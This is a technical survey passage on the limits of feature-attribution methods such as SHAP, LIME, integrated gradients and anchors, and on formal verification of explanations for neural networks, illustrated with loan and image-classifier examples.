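Take a model with a single feature that ranges from −1 to 1, and explain its prediction at x = 0. The background data are spread evenly over the range. The user wants to know what happens within 0.2 of the input. In this window, model A outputs x, so raising the feature raises the output, and model B outputs −x, so raising the feature lowers it. Outside the window, both models follow straight lines between the values in the table:

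| Feature | −1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2.7 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −2.3 |
| Model B | −2.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −2.7 |

Each model averages 0 inside the window and −1.25 outside it, where 80% of the background data lies, so its overall average is −1. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the prediction minus the average output, which is 0 − (−1) = 1 for both models. SHAP gives this value, as does integrated gradients when averaged over the same background. A third model that outputs 0 everywhere in the window and averages −1.25 outside it also gets 1, so the attribution doesn't even show whether the output responds to the feature near the input.

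Conversely, the attribution can change even when the model's behavior in the window doesn't. If a model averages m outside the window and otherwise behaves like model A, its attribution is −0.8m, which depends only on the region the user didn't ask about. Changing m from −1.25 to 1.25 changes the attribution from 1 to −1.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs of models exist for any number of features. They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be "the output rises with this feature inside the window" and the alternative "the output falls". The user may apply any rule that turns the attributions into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis across all models that satisfy it. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting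 the null hypothesis across all models that satisfy the alternative.

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. One who always rejects has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Guessing of this kind always gives a total of 1, and the theorem says that no rule based on a complete and linear method does better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

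The proof uses two models with the same attributions, one satisfying each hypothesis. The rule receives the same numbers for both, so it rejects with the same probability p. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

The harder part is constructing the two models, which Bilodeau and colleagues do by adding up functions of one feature each. By linearity, a feature's attribution then depends only on its own function, and completeness fixes its value as in the example above. They can give the feature any attribution by tilting that function outside the window. The features in these counterexamples don't interact, so the problem is different from the one in the loan model, where income and savings only count together.

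The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be continuous around the input, and some background data must lie outside the window. A single training example there is enough, and a black image used as the baseline is usually enough too. Yes/no features like those of the loan model don't qualify, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for discrete features with more than a few values. Second, the set of possible models must include functions that behave as required inside the window and are piecewise linear outside it. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy this because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

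Limiting how steep the model may be doesn't solve this problem. If no slope may exceed 1 in size, flatter versions of models A and B still have the same attribution, now 0.32.

The theorem covers interventional SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for observational SHAP, but it would require a different proof. LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

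The theorem applies both to recourse, meaning advice on whether to raise or lower a feature, and to the search for irrelevant cues such as a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. This inference fails even for the model f(x) = x, which has a slope of 1 but an attribution of zero at x = 0 when the background data average 0.

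### How often the sign is wrong

Specificity and sensitivity describe the least favourable model, so a rule could be right for almost every model and still fail by this standard. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but gives no error rate. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often the attribution and the slope have opposite signs across a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. They explain the prediction at x = 1, using background data for which x averages 0 and xⁿ averages between ½ and 1. The signs disagree in between a quarter and half of cases.

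For n = 2, suppose half the background data lie at −0.9 and half at 0.9. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.19a − 1. Their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and about 5.3, which happens 31% of the time. For example, when a = 1, raising the feature raises the output, but the attribution is −0.81. If the background data are instead spread evenly from −1 to 1, which doesn't meet the condition on xⁿ, the signs disagree 24% of the time.

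A user who knows that the model has the form ax² − x, and who knows the background data, can still work out the slope from the attribution by solving 0.19a − 1 = −0.81 to get a = 1. But the sign of the attribution alone doesn't show whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. What a user can learn from an attribution depends on what they already know about the model.

### Credit for a feature that makes no difference

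In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) argue that neither Shapley values nor LIME reliably detect which features matter locally, even when both are computed exactly and the features are independent. A small example shows how this can happen with SHAP. A bank's model uses only savings for employees and only whether there is a guarantor for self-employed applicants. The applicant is an employee with savings and a guarantor, and the baseline is a self-employed person with neither.

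| Feature | SHAP attribution | Change in output if only this feature is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | 0.5 | −1 |
| Guarantor | 0.5 | 0 |

Having a guarantor doesn't change the model's output for this applicant or any other employee, yet it gets half the credit. In three of the six possible orders, SHAP reveals the guarantor before the employment status. The model still treats the applicant as self-employed at that point, so the guarantor changes the output from 0 to 1. The attribution is a correct average over all the orders, but an adviser could wrongly tell this applicant to keep the guarantor because of it.

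### Tasks that the gradient and direct queries can solve

The plain gradient does better when the question concerns very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who has to distinguish models whose output changes by at most δε/2 when the feature moves by up to δ from models whose output changes by more than δε. They state that for a small enough δ, a rule based on the gradient does this with specificity and sensitivity both equal to 1. Complete and linear methods can't be relied on to beat guessing at the same task, however small δ is, because they still depend on background data far from the input.

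Their proof chooses δ after fixing the model, however, so it doesn't provide one window that works for every model. A network can be flat for half of any given window and steep beyond that, so its gradient at the input is zero even though the output changes a lot. If curvature is limited so that the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, the rule works for every such model as long as δ is no larger than ε/(2β).

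Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend answering the user's specific question by querying the model directly. If the output can change by at most 1 per unit of a feature, four evenly spaced queries are enough to detect any change of at least 0.01 that occurs when the feature increases by up to 0.05. For a watermark of ten pixels that can all change at once, they calculate that roughly 20,000 queries detect such a change over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, so this approach suits narrow questions about a few features.

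### When an explanation narrows down the model

Günther and colleagues don't fix a question in advance. Recall that they call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of possible models. Their measure of complexity is called the Rademacher complexity. Draw n random inputs and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Find the function g in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels σᵢ, in the sense that it makes

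(1/n) · Σ σᵢ · g(xᵢ)

as large as possible. The complexity is the average of this maximum over many draws. If all outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels scores 1. A set with only one function scores 0, because coin tosses agree with it as often as they disagree.

Suppose the user knows the model is a straight line through the origin with a slope between −1 and 1. With one random input x between −1 and 1, the best line scores |x|, which averages 0.5. The gradient is the line's slope, so once the user learns it, only one line remains possible. The complexity falls from 0.5 to 0, so the explanation is informative.

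Now suppose the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. Before the explanation, the complexity is 1 because, for any labels at the n inputs, some function in the set matches them. The complexity is still 1 after the explanation, because we can bend each of these functions in a tiny region around x₀, the input being explained, to give it the required slope there. The gradient rules out many functions but doesn't limit what the model may do anywhere else.

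A model that closely follows a simple function can have the same problem. The function x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x) never differs from the straight line x by more than 0.001, but its slope is 11 at 0 and falls as low as −9 elsewhere. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are not informative for linear functions with small, steep wiggles of this kind. For differentiable functions, limiting the steepness alone doesn't change this result. For gradients to be informative, the slope must also change slowly, which again means limiting the curvature.

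| Explanation | Not informative if the model can be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or a polynomial of any degree | a function with limited slopes and curvature, or a polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP (interventional) | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | a decision tree of limited depth |
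| Anchor with precision below 1 | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | | a decision tree of any depth |

The result for SHAP is less obvious than the one for gradients, because SHAP uses the model's behaviour across the whole range of the background data. With d features, the attributions give only d equations for 2^d − 1 unknown coalition averages, so ten features give 10 equations for 1,023 unknowns. The attributions at x₀ also depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep tree can match any labels at n random inputs by putting each one in a leaf too small to contain any input that shares a feature value with x₀, and its other leaves can produce the required attributions.

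Correlated features make this even easier. Suppose income and savings are always equal in the real data. SHAP will still run the model on applicants with high income and low savings. Günther and colleagues show that, for certain simple functions on such data, changing the outputs for these non-existent applicants can produce the required attributions without altering any real prediction.

An explanation is uninformative under this definition if it doesn't restrict what the model can do on any finite set of new inputs, but it can still give the user statistical information. An anchor with 95% precision is uninformative for deep trees because the allowed 5% of exceptions can be confined to tiny leaves around any n inputs, so a suitable tree can match any labels there. Yet the anchor tells the user that the next input drawn from the same distribution, if the rule applies to it, will get the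 same prediction with 95% probability. Similarly, subtracting the sum of the SHAP values from the prediction gives the model's average output over the background data, which the user may not have known.

The positive results may also be weaker than they seem, because an explanation counts as informative if it reduces complexity at all. For functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid, Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative once the number of inputs n reaches the number of cells minus one. With ten features and four intervals per feature, that is more than a million inputs. They also point out that image classifiers can have low curvature and still be accurate, so even a set of low-curvature functions can be quite complex. They leave measuring how much information an explanation provides to later work.

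### Explanations that cover a region

An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative for trees of any depth, because the prediction is the same throughout a region, apart from exceptions of zero probability. Günther and colleagues suggest improving gradient explanations similarly. The developer would report the gradient with a radius r and a number δ, and attest that the gradients at any two points within r of the input differ by at most δ times the distance between the points. This would make the gradient informative for all differentiable functions with limited slopes, which it is not on its own.

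Such a statement supports a universal claim. If the slope for one feature is 1 and δ is 2, raising that feature by 0.1 will raise the output by between 0.09 and 0.11, as long as 0.1 is within the radius. A counterfactual also supports a universal claim if it is the nearest input with a different prediction, because every closer input must then get the original prediction. Practical software usually just searches for some close input with a different prediction, and the result isn't informative for large classes of models.

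Someone has to verify the attested statement, and a finite number of queries can't do that without further assumptions. An outsider who sees only random cases also faces the difficulty with improbable regions that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe. A developer with access to the weights has a better chance of verifying the statement, particularly for small networks.

### No single best neighbourhood

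Han and colleagues treat LIME, SmoothGrad, SHAP and other methods as ways of fitting a linear function to the model. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method of this kind is best for every neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues summarise the theorem as meaning that there is always some neighbourhood where the attribution doesn't match the model.

The two LIME fits of the loan model, one with equal weights and one with a narrow kernel, illustrate this. The table gives each fit's weighted sum of squared errors, measured in both ways:

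| | Error with equal weights | Error with narrow-kernel weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with equal weights | 0.25 | 0.077 |
| Fit with narrow kernel | 0.67 | 0.010 |

Each fit is the best linear function for its own weights and does much worse with the other's. Users who know which changes they care about can choose the neighbourhood accordingly, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can fail even in the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

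### Recourse and robustness

People usually want an explanation to be robust, so that two nearly identical applicants get nearly identical attributions. They also want it to indicate a change that would reverse a refusal. Another impossibility theorem shows that no method that returns a single attribution can always meet both requirements. The theorem applies to LIME and SmoothGrad as well as SHAP and integrated gradients.

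A bank might approve loans below £10,000 because the risk is small and loans above £30,000 because they are secured on a house, but refuse everything in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by up to £12,000. Someone who asks for £15,000 can only succeed by asking for less, so the attribution of the amount has to be negative to point the right way. Someone who asks for £25,000 can only succeed by asking for more, so it has to be positive. If small changes in the amount cause only small changes in the attribution, the attribution must be zero somewhere between £15,000 and £25,000. It then gives an applicant no direction, even though changing the amount by £12,000 or less would get the loan approved.

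Bilodeau and colleagues note that this failure occurs near the point where the right direction switches, whereas their own theorem applies to any input. This failure is also easier to avoid. A method could return two attributions for the applicant in the middle, one for asking for less and one for asking for more, or the developer could give up robustness and let the advice change abruptly at £20,000.

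### Do the theorems apply to trained networks?

The obvious objection to all these theorems is that training doesn't produce arbitrary functions. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that, under their theory, the data or the learning algorithm could still give networks additional structure that makes attributions reliable in practice.

The counterexamples are simple, and there are infinitely many of them. Models A and B, for instance, are both humps with a peak slightly to one side of the input, and three ReLU units are enough to compute either one. Many real quantities rise and then fall in this way, such as a drug's effect as the dose increases, so the objection is weaker here than against the contrived bumps of the previous section. The average result for polynomials also shows that errors are frequent even when the model isn't specially chosen. Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP and integrated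 gradients on trained networks and found them close to guessing in most cases.

They also defend using worst cases by comparing their test with ordinary statistical tests, which must keep their promised error rate for every distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis. But statisticians get useful tests by stating assumptions, such as normally distributed errors, and people who use attributions could do the same. Unless they can name a property of the network that rules out model B, they have no proof that an attribution of 1 means "rising". They might still have good experimental evidence, but only for a statistical claim about networks trained in a particular way on particular data.

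Günther and colleagues build such assumptions into their definition by letting the user's knowledge narrow the set of possible models. Their answer for trained networks therefore depends on what anyone can establish about those networks. The curvature condition, for example, fails for ordinary ReLU networks, whose slopes jump wherever a unit switches on or off. Günther and colleagues add that the problem remains even when everyone is honest, because a developer debugging their own model gets the same attributions as a suspicious customer, with the same information missing.

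Some people object that a local explanation is only meant to give the reasons for one decision, not to reveal the rest of the function. Günther and colleagues reply that all practical methods also examine the model at other inputs, so the explanation depends on its behaviour there. They also doubt that anyone can judge the quality of an explanation method by looking at single explanations. This reply is convincing for recourse and for finding irrelevant cues, since both concern other inputs. It matters less to someone who only wants a record of how SHAP divided one prediction.

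### Linear and additive models

For a linear model, exact attributions are enough to answer the user's question. The gradient is the list of weights, and anyone who knows a feature's background average can work out its weight from its SHAP value, unless the feature's value equals that average.

An additive model is a sum of one curve per feature. SHAP gives the height of each curve at the input, minus the curve's average over the background data. A single explanation therefore provides one point on each curve, and explanations for many applicants would trace the curves out. How the curves behave between those points still depends on how smooth they are, which is why SHAP can be misleading about models A and B even though both are additive. It is also why Günther and colleagues get a negative result for sums of deep one-feature trees. They argue that adding more explanations doesn't help when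 each one is uninformative.

Even a correct attribution can mislead people about the world outside the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* summarises proofs that gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give non-zero attributions to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model to correct another feature. Suppose that only regular income predicts repayment, but the bank records total income and one-off bonuses. The best linear model subtracts the bonus from the total. If bonuses are unrelated to regular income, they are also unrelated to repayment, yet the bonus gets a weight of −1. An applicant with an above-average bonus therefore gets a negative attribution for it. This describes the model accurately, since a larger bonus with the same total income lowers the score, but it doesn't mean that people with larger bonuses are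 less likely to repay.

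## What formal verification finds and what it can guarantee

Formal verification is the automated search for a proof, based on a network's weights, that a claim holds for every input in a region. A finite number of queries can't confirm such a claim. Researchers have used formal verification to check explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors, to calculate exact SHAP values, and to build explanations that come with a proof.

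### How a verifier covers a whole region

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) describes as one of the basic tools of the field. It replaces each input value with a range and calculates the range that each layer can produce. In the loan network, an income of 0 and savings anywhere from 0 to 1 put x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 between −1.5 and −0.5, so one short calculation proves that the network refuses the loan for infinitely many inputs.

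For other networks, the ranges are too wide to prove anything. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 that approves when this score is positive:

max(x − 0.5, 0) − max(x − 0.4, 0)

The second term is never smaller than the first, so the network never approves. But interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, even though both depend on the same x. It gives 0 to 0.5 for the first term and 0 to 0.6 for the second, so it can only place the score between −0.6 and 0.5.

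Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If the first unit is off, the score is 0 minus a non-negative number, so it is at most 0. If the first unit is on, x is at least 0.5, so the second unit is also on and the score is exactly −0.1. Neither case allows an approval, which completes the proof.

Branch and bound automates this reasoning. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) explains that the verifier calculates bounds for the whole region and, if these don't settle the question, picks a ReLU unit that could be on or off and treats the two cases separately. It also searches for a counterexample, partly by following gradients towards a different prediction. Each split can double the number of cases, so the time can grow exponentially with the number of units. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

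In practice, a verifier therefore ends with a proof, a counterexample, or a timeout that leaves the question open. De Palma and colleagues stop theirs after 60 or 300 seconds per question.

### Sufficient reasons and the deletion algorithm

For an input x and a region Ω around it, a set of features S is a sufficient reason, meaning that it fixes the prediction, if

for every x′ in Ω: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(x′) = f(x)

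For tables, Ω can contain every combination of values. For images, it usually contains only pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a radius ε.

The set of all features always qualifies, so the aim is a set with nothing superfluous in it. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, set out the standard deletion algorithm:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its original value.
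2. Free one feature, and ask the verifier whether the prediction can now change.
3. If it can't, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again.
4. Go on to the next feature until all have had a turn.

Take an applicant with neither high income nor high savings, whom the loan model refuses:

| Freed | Most favourable case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Income | income 1, savings 0: refused | income stays free |
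| Income and savings | income 1, savings 1: approved | fix savings again |

The explanation is "no high savings", which guarantees a refusal whatever the income. Testing savings first would have given "no high income" instead. Both explanations are correct, but an applicant who receives one cannot tell that the other exists. For the approved applicant, both features stay fixed whichever is tested first.

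The result is subset-minimal, meaning no feature can be dropped from it without losing sufficiency, but it may not be the smallest sufficient reason. If a bank approves anyone who owns a house or has both high income and high savings, an applicant with all three has two subset-minimal explanations, "house" and "income and savings". Deleting the house first leads to the longer one.

### Checking LIME, SHAP and Anchors with a solver

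A solver can also test an explanation that came from sampling. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) did this in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They translated boosted trees into logical formulas and took the features that each method had picked out for a prediction. They then asked whether any input with the same values for those features gets a different prediction. If so, they counted the explanation as incorrect:

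| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 61% | 71% | 81% |
| Lending | 24% | 17% | 3% |
| Reoffending (Recidivism) | 94% | 86% | 99% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 72% | 60% | 84% |
| German credit | 85% | 63% | over 99% |

These rates are high partly because the test is strict. An explanation fails if there is a single counterexample anywhere in the space of possible inputs, even one that matches no real person. LIME and SHAP were not presented as finding features that fix the prediction, and an anchor allows up to 5% of exceptions. The table therefore shows how often a user would be wrong to assume that the features in an explanation are enough to determine the prediction, not how often the methods fail to do what was claimed for them.

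Each anchor comes with a stated precision, so a fairer test is to measure that precision. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) encoded binarized neural networks as logical formulas and used a model counter, a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has. These counts give a rule's precision, which is the fraction of inputs satisfying the rule that get the original prediction. The results varied between datasets, and the measured precision was often lower than Anchors had reported.

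Some of this gap arises because counting gives every possible input the same weight, while the Anchors sampler takes its values from real data. This choice of distribution can change the precision a lot even without sampling error, as with the rule "high income" for the loan model. Low precision under counting proves that many exceptions exist, but not that customers will run into them.

### Do exact Shapley values rank irrelevant features too high?

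Sufficient reasons also give a strict definition of relevance. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason. In *On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2024), Huang and Marques-Silva present classifiers for which exact Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

A small case of this kind takes two features. Let a bank's model sort applicants into numbered categories:

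| High income | High savings | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An applicant with both features is in category 1. High income alone guarantees this, so income is relevant and savings is not. If all four rows are equally common in the background data, the average output is 1.5. It becomes 1 when income is known, 0.5 when savings is known, and 1 when both are. Revealing income first changes the average output by −0.5, and revealing it second changes it by +0.5, so income's Shapley value is 0 even though it determines the category. Savings gets −0.5, which is the whole difference between the average output and this applicant's output.

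Changing the value function repairs this example, but not every case. One can object to averaging the category numbers because they are only labels. If the value function instead uses 1 for "same category as the applicant" and 0 for any other, income gets 0.5 and savings gets 0. But suppose a model approves everyone with high income and, through a quirk of training, also people who have neither high income, savings nor a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, high income is the only minimal sufficient reason, yet savings and the guarantor still get −0.04 each, against 0.46 for income.

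*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) changes the value function so that it agrees with sufficient reasons. One such function sets v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient reason and to 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then always gets a score of zero, because adding it to an insufficient set never makes the set sufficient.

The dispute is thus more about the value function than about Shapley's formula, and which value function to use depends on what the user wants to know. Ordinary SHAP describes how the average output changes as features become known, and an irrelevant feature can change that average. The strict definition of relevance does not match every intuition either. In the previous section's example of an employee with savings and a guarantor, "savings and a guarantor" is also a minimal sufficient reason, because it secures approval whatever the employment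 status. The guarantor is therefore relevant, although removing it alone changes nothing. The sufficiency-based values are two thirds for savings and one sixth for the guarantor.

### Exact SHAP values for neural networks

Until recently, anyone who wanted exact SHAP values for an ordinary network had to evaluate every coalition. Boetius and colleagues avoid this by bounding many coalitions at once. They divide the coalitions into groups, called branches, according to which features a coalition must include and which it must leave out. For each branch B, a verifier calculates a lower and an upper limit on the amount that feature i adds to any coalition in it. The exact attribution then satisfies

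Σ Λ(B) · lower(B) ≤ φᵢ ≤ Σ Λ(B) · upper(B)

Λ(B) is the total Shapley weight of the coalitions in the branch. If the branch fixes whether each of s features is included, and r of them are, this weight is 1 / [(s + 1) · C(s, r)]. When the limits are too far apart, the algorithm splits a branch on another feature.

Suppose the approved loan applicant, with the baseline "neither feature", has thirty more features that the model ignores. There are then 2³¹ coalitions without income, or about two billion. With all of them in one branch, income adds between 0 and 1, so its attribution could be anything in that range. Splitting on savings gives two branches with weight ½ each. Income adds exactly 0 in the branch without savings and exactly 1 in the other, so these two branches are enough to show that its attribution is 0.5, without evaluating every coalition.

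Something similar happened with a convolutional network for handwritten digits. Boetius and colleagues divided an image into 64 superpixels, which form more than 10¹⁹ coalitions, and obtained the exact values in 34 seconds. They explain that the output stayed constant across large groups of coalitions, and the verifier could detect this. For tables, they trained networks on public datasets and used 100 background rows. These are median times for three of the datasets:

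| Dataset | Coalitions | Within 10% of the output | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 2²⁵ | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 2³⁰ | 49 s | 322 s | no result |
| Sonar | 2⁶⁰ | 13 s | no result | no result |

Evaluating every coalition was faster than the new method up to about a million coalitions, but ran out of memory beyond that. The number of features doesn't predict the difficulty well, since the new method failed to give tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features. The type of unit also affects the running time. On one dataset, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network but 670 seconds for one with tanh units, whose curves never become exactly linear.

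Exact values also make it possible to test sampling estimators on networks that could not be used for such tests before. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, as it had been on trees. TreeMSR, the tree-based version of RegressionMSR, did well on some datasets and badly on others, which its results on tree models had not suggested. A single sampled estimate is still much faster than a proof, but it gives no indication of its error. To measure the spread, Boetius and colleagues repeated each estimate 100 times with the largest samples that fitted in memory. On a mushroom dataset, this took 346 seconds with Kernel SHAP, while computing the exact answer took 25 seconds.

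The proof concerns the attribution and nothing else, so it can't tell apart the two loan networks that both get 0.5 and 0.5.

### Verified explanations of image classifiers

VeriX, introduced by Wu, Wu and Barrett in 2023, applies the deletion algorithm to images, with one verifier query per pixel. Its successor, VeriX+, tests pixels in groups and halves a group when the verifier can't free all of it. FaVeX, by De Palma and colleagues, speeds this up by reusing earlier results. It starts each query from the case distinctions made in the previous one. It also saves the altered image that came closest to changing the prediction and first varies only the newly freed pixels in that image.

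The FaVeX paper reran the older strategies with its own verifier, so that only the strategies differed. On a handwritten-digit network with 20 ReLU units, the VeriX strategy took an average of 183 seconds per image, VeriX+ took 65 and FaVeX took 21. Explanations from all three averaged 71 of the 784 pixels.

Larger networks cause a different problem, because most questions time out. The standard procedure keeps a pixel fixed after a timeout, so the explanation mixes pixels that matter with pixels the verifier couldn't settle. On convolutional networks, every pixel in the standard explanations was there because of a timeout. FaVeX can label such pixels "unknown" and let them vary in later questions, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The table gives the results on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

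| ReLU units (approx.) | Radius ε | Pixels in the explanation | Of these, unknown | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | none | 21 s |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | none | 48 s |
| 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 10 min |
| 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 74 min |

The averages for the largest network come from only three images. Fixing all the listed pixels, including the unknown ones, guarantees the prediction. The name "counterfactuals" overstates what was shown about the other listed pixels. The verifier found a different prediction after freeing each of them, but unknown pixels were free as well. De Palma and colleagues give a worked example with nine features in which a feature that the standard procedure proves unnecessary can be labelled a counterfactual.

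*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) tries to free many pixels in one step. Testing pixels separately and then freeing all that pass would be unsafe. In the altered loan network, where one feature is enough for approval, an applicant with both could lose either one and still be approved, but not both. FAME therefore treats the gap between the predicted class's score and a rival's as a budget. It uses linear bounds on the network to calculate the most each pixel could raise the rival's score. If the rival trails by 10 and three pixels could raise its score by at most 2, 3 and 7, the first two can vary together because their total is 5, but all three cannot because their total is 12.

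With several rival classes, choosing the largest affordable group is a knapsack problem, and FAME uses a fast approximate rule. The bounds become tighter when fewer pixels may vary, so it limits that number, frees a group, recalculates and repeats. An optional final run of VeriX+ removes any pixels that are still superfluous. On small networks for digits and traffic signs, the results were:

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
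|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

Explanations for the fully connected network on traffic signs were larger, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently smaller. In the last row, the final run took over two minutes and left the average size unchanged, so nearly all the time went into proving that no pixel was unnecessary.

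All these methods guard against a change to any other class. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out that some mistakes are much worse than others. If the class a network is most likely to confuse with a stop sign is "no passing", an ordinary verified explanation mostly reflects the boundary between those two classes, although confusion with "60 km/h" would be more dangerous. Their method ranks pixels by how strongly they push the network towards a class that the user names. It then finds the longest run of top-ranked pixels that can all vary within the radius while that class still scores below the predicted one.

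Here the highlighted pixels vary and the rest of the image stays fixed, which is the reverse of a sufficient reason. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues also use a condition that covers only two classes. Proving it shows that the score for "60 km/h" stays below the score for "stop", but a third class could still score higher than both.

### Networks built to be easier to explain

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is much harder than finding a subset-minimal one, because it can take exponentially many verifier queries, each of them NP-hard. Neural additive models, which add up one curve per feature, are an exception.

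A verifier can examine each curve on its own and find how far the score could fall if that feature varied. Suppose an applicant's score is 1.0 above the threshold, and four features could lower it by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Freeing the three features with the smallest drops could lower the score by at most 0.9, which keeps it above the threshold, so the fourth feature alone is a sufficient reason. The deletion algorithm could give a much larger one. If it frees the fourth feature first, the score could end up only 0.1 above the threshold, so the other three features have to stay fixed.

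Bassan and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. It narrows down the largest fall for each feature only as far as needed to rank the features, then finds the cut-off by binary search. After the ranking, the number of verifier queries grows with the logarithm of the number of features. In their experiments, the algorithm produced smaller explanations than deletion did, and took less time.

People usually read an additive model by plotting each of its curves from sampled points, which can miss a narrow dip. In an example with home-equity credit data, a user could conclude from the plots that one feature alone secures a positive result, although small changes in either of two other features can reverse it.

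Additive models can't represent every decision, such as those of the bank that looks at savings for employees and at guarantors for the self-employed. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) adds terms that depend on several features at once. The paper proves that, in the worst case, finding the smallest sufficient reason then becomes as hard as for general networks, even if each term uses only a small fixed number of features.

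Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around this. One is to require that few terms share features. The other is a stricter condition called strong sufficiency, which lets a free feature take a different value in each term. In their example, a free yes/no feature appears in two terms. When it is 0, the terms are −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they are 3 and −2, so the sum is always 1 and the prediction doesn't change. Under strong sufficiency, the feature can be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, which makes both terms −2, so the explanation fails because of a case that can never occur. An explanation that passes is certainly sufficient, but it may include more features than necessary. Across nine benchmarks, these explanations were still smaller than those from the deletion algorithm.

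### Certificates from sampling

For networks too large for a verifier, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical alternative in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They start from an explanation that selects some features and mask the others. The explanation is stable up to radius r if revealing any combination of up to r masked features leaves the prediction unchanged. Proving this for every combination is hard, so they measure "soft stability", the share of these combinations that leave the prediction unchanged.

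The sampler draws combinations uniformly at random and queries the network on each. By Hoeffding's inequality, 150 queries estimate the share to within 0.1 with at least 90% probability. The certificate is thus a statistical claim about one input, one explanation, one way of masking and one radius. It is defined relative to the prediction for the masked input, which may differ from the prediction for the complete input.

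It has the same weakness as other sampled guarantees. Suppose an image has 50 patches, the explanation selects 10, and r is 5. If revealing two particular patches together always changes the prediction, the prediction changes for 1.2% of the combinations. There is a 16% chance that 150 draws include none of these combinations, and the estimated stability is then 100%. The certificate is still valid because the true stability, 98.8%, is within its margin of error, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the prediction never changes.

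### Which inputs a proof covers

The proofs for images hold only within a small radius. For the network with 20 units, the guarantee covers every image that has the same values in the 71 fixed pixels and differs by at most 0.1 in each of the others. A digit written by another person would almost never meet these conditions. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's terms, the explanation has zero loss but almost no local mass. Such a proof is therefore very useful for judging how tampering and noise affect the network's output, but it is of very little use for predicting how the network will classify a new digit.

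The explanation also depends on the radius. If the radius is small enough, no change within it can alter the prediction, so the empty set is a sufficient reason. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore average only over images whose prediction can change within the radius. As the radius grows, more pixels have to stay fixed, and the verifier's bounds become looser. At a radius of 0.25, the explanations for the largest network that De Palma and colleagues tested covered more than half the image, which is too much to show which parts mattered.

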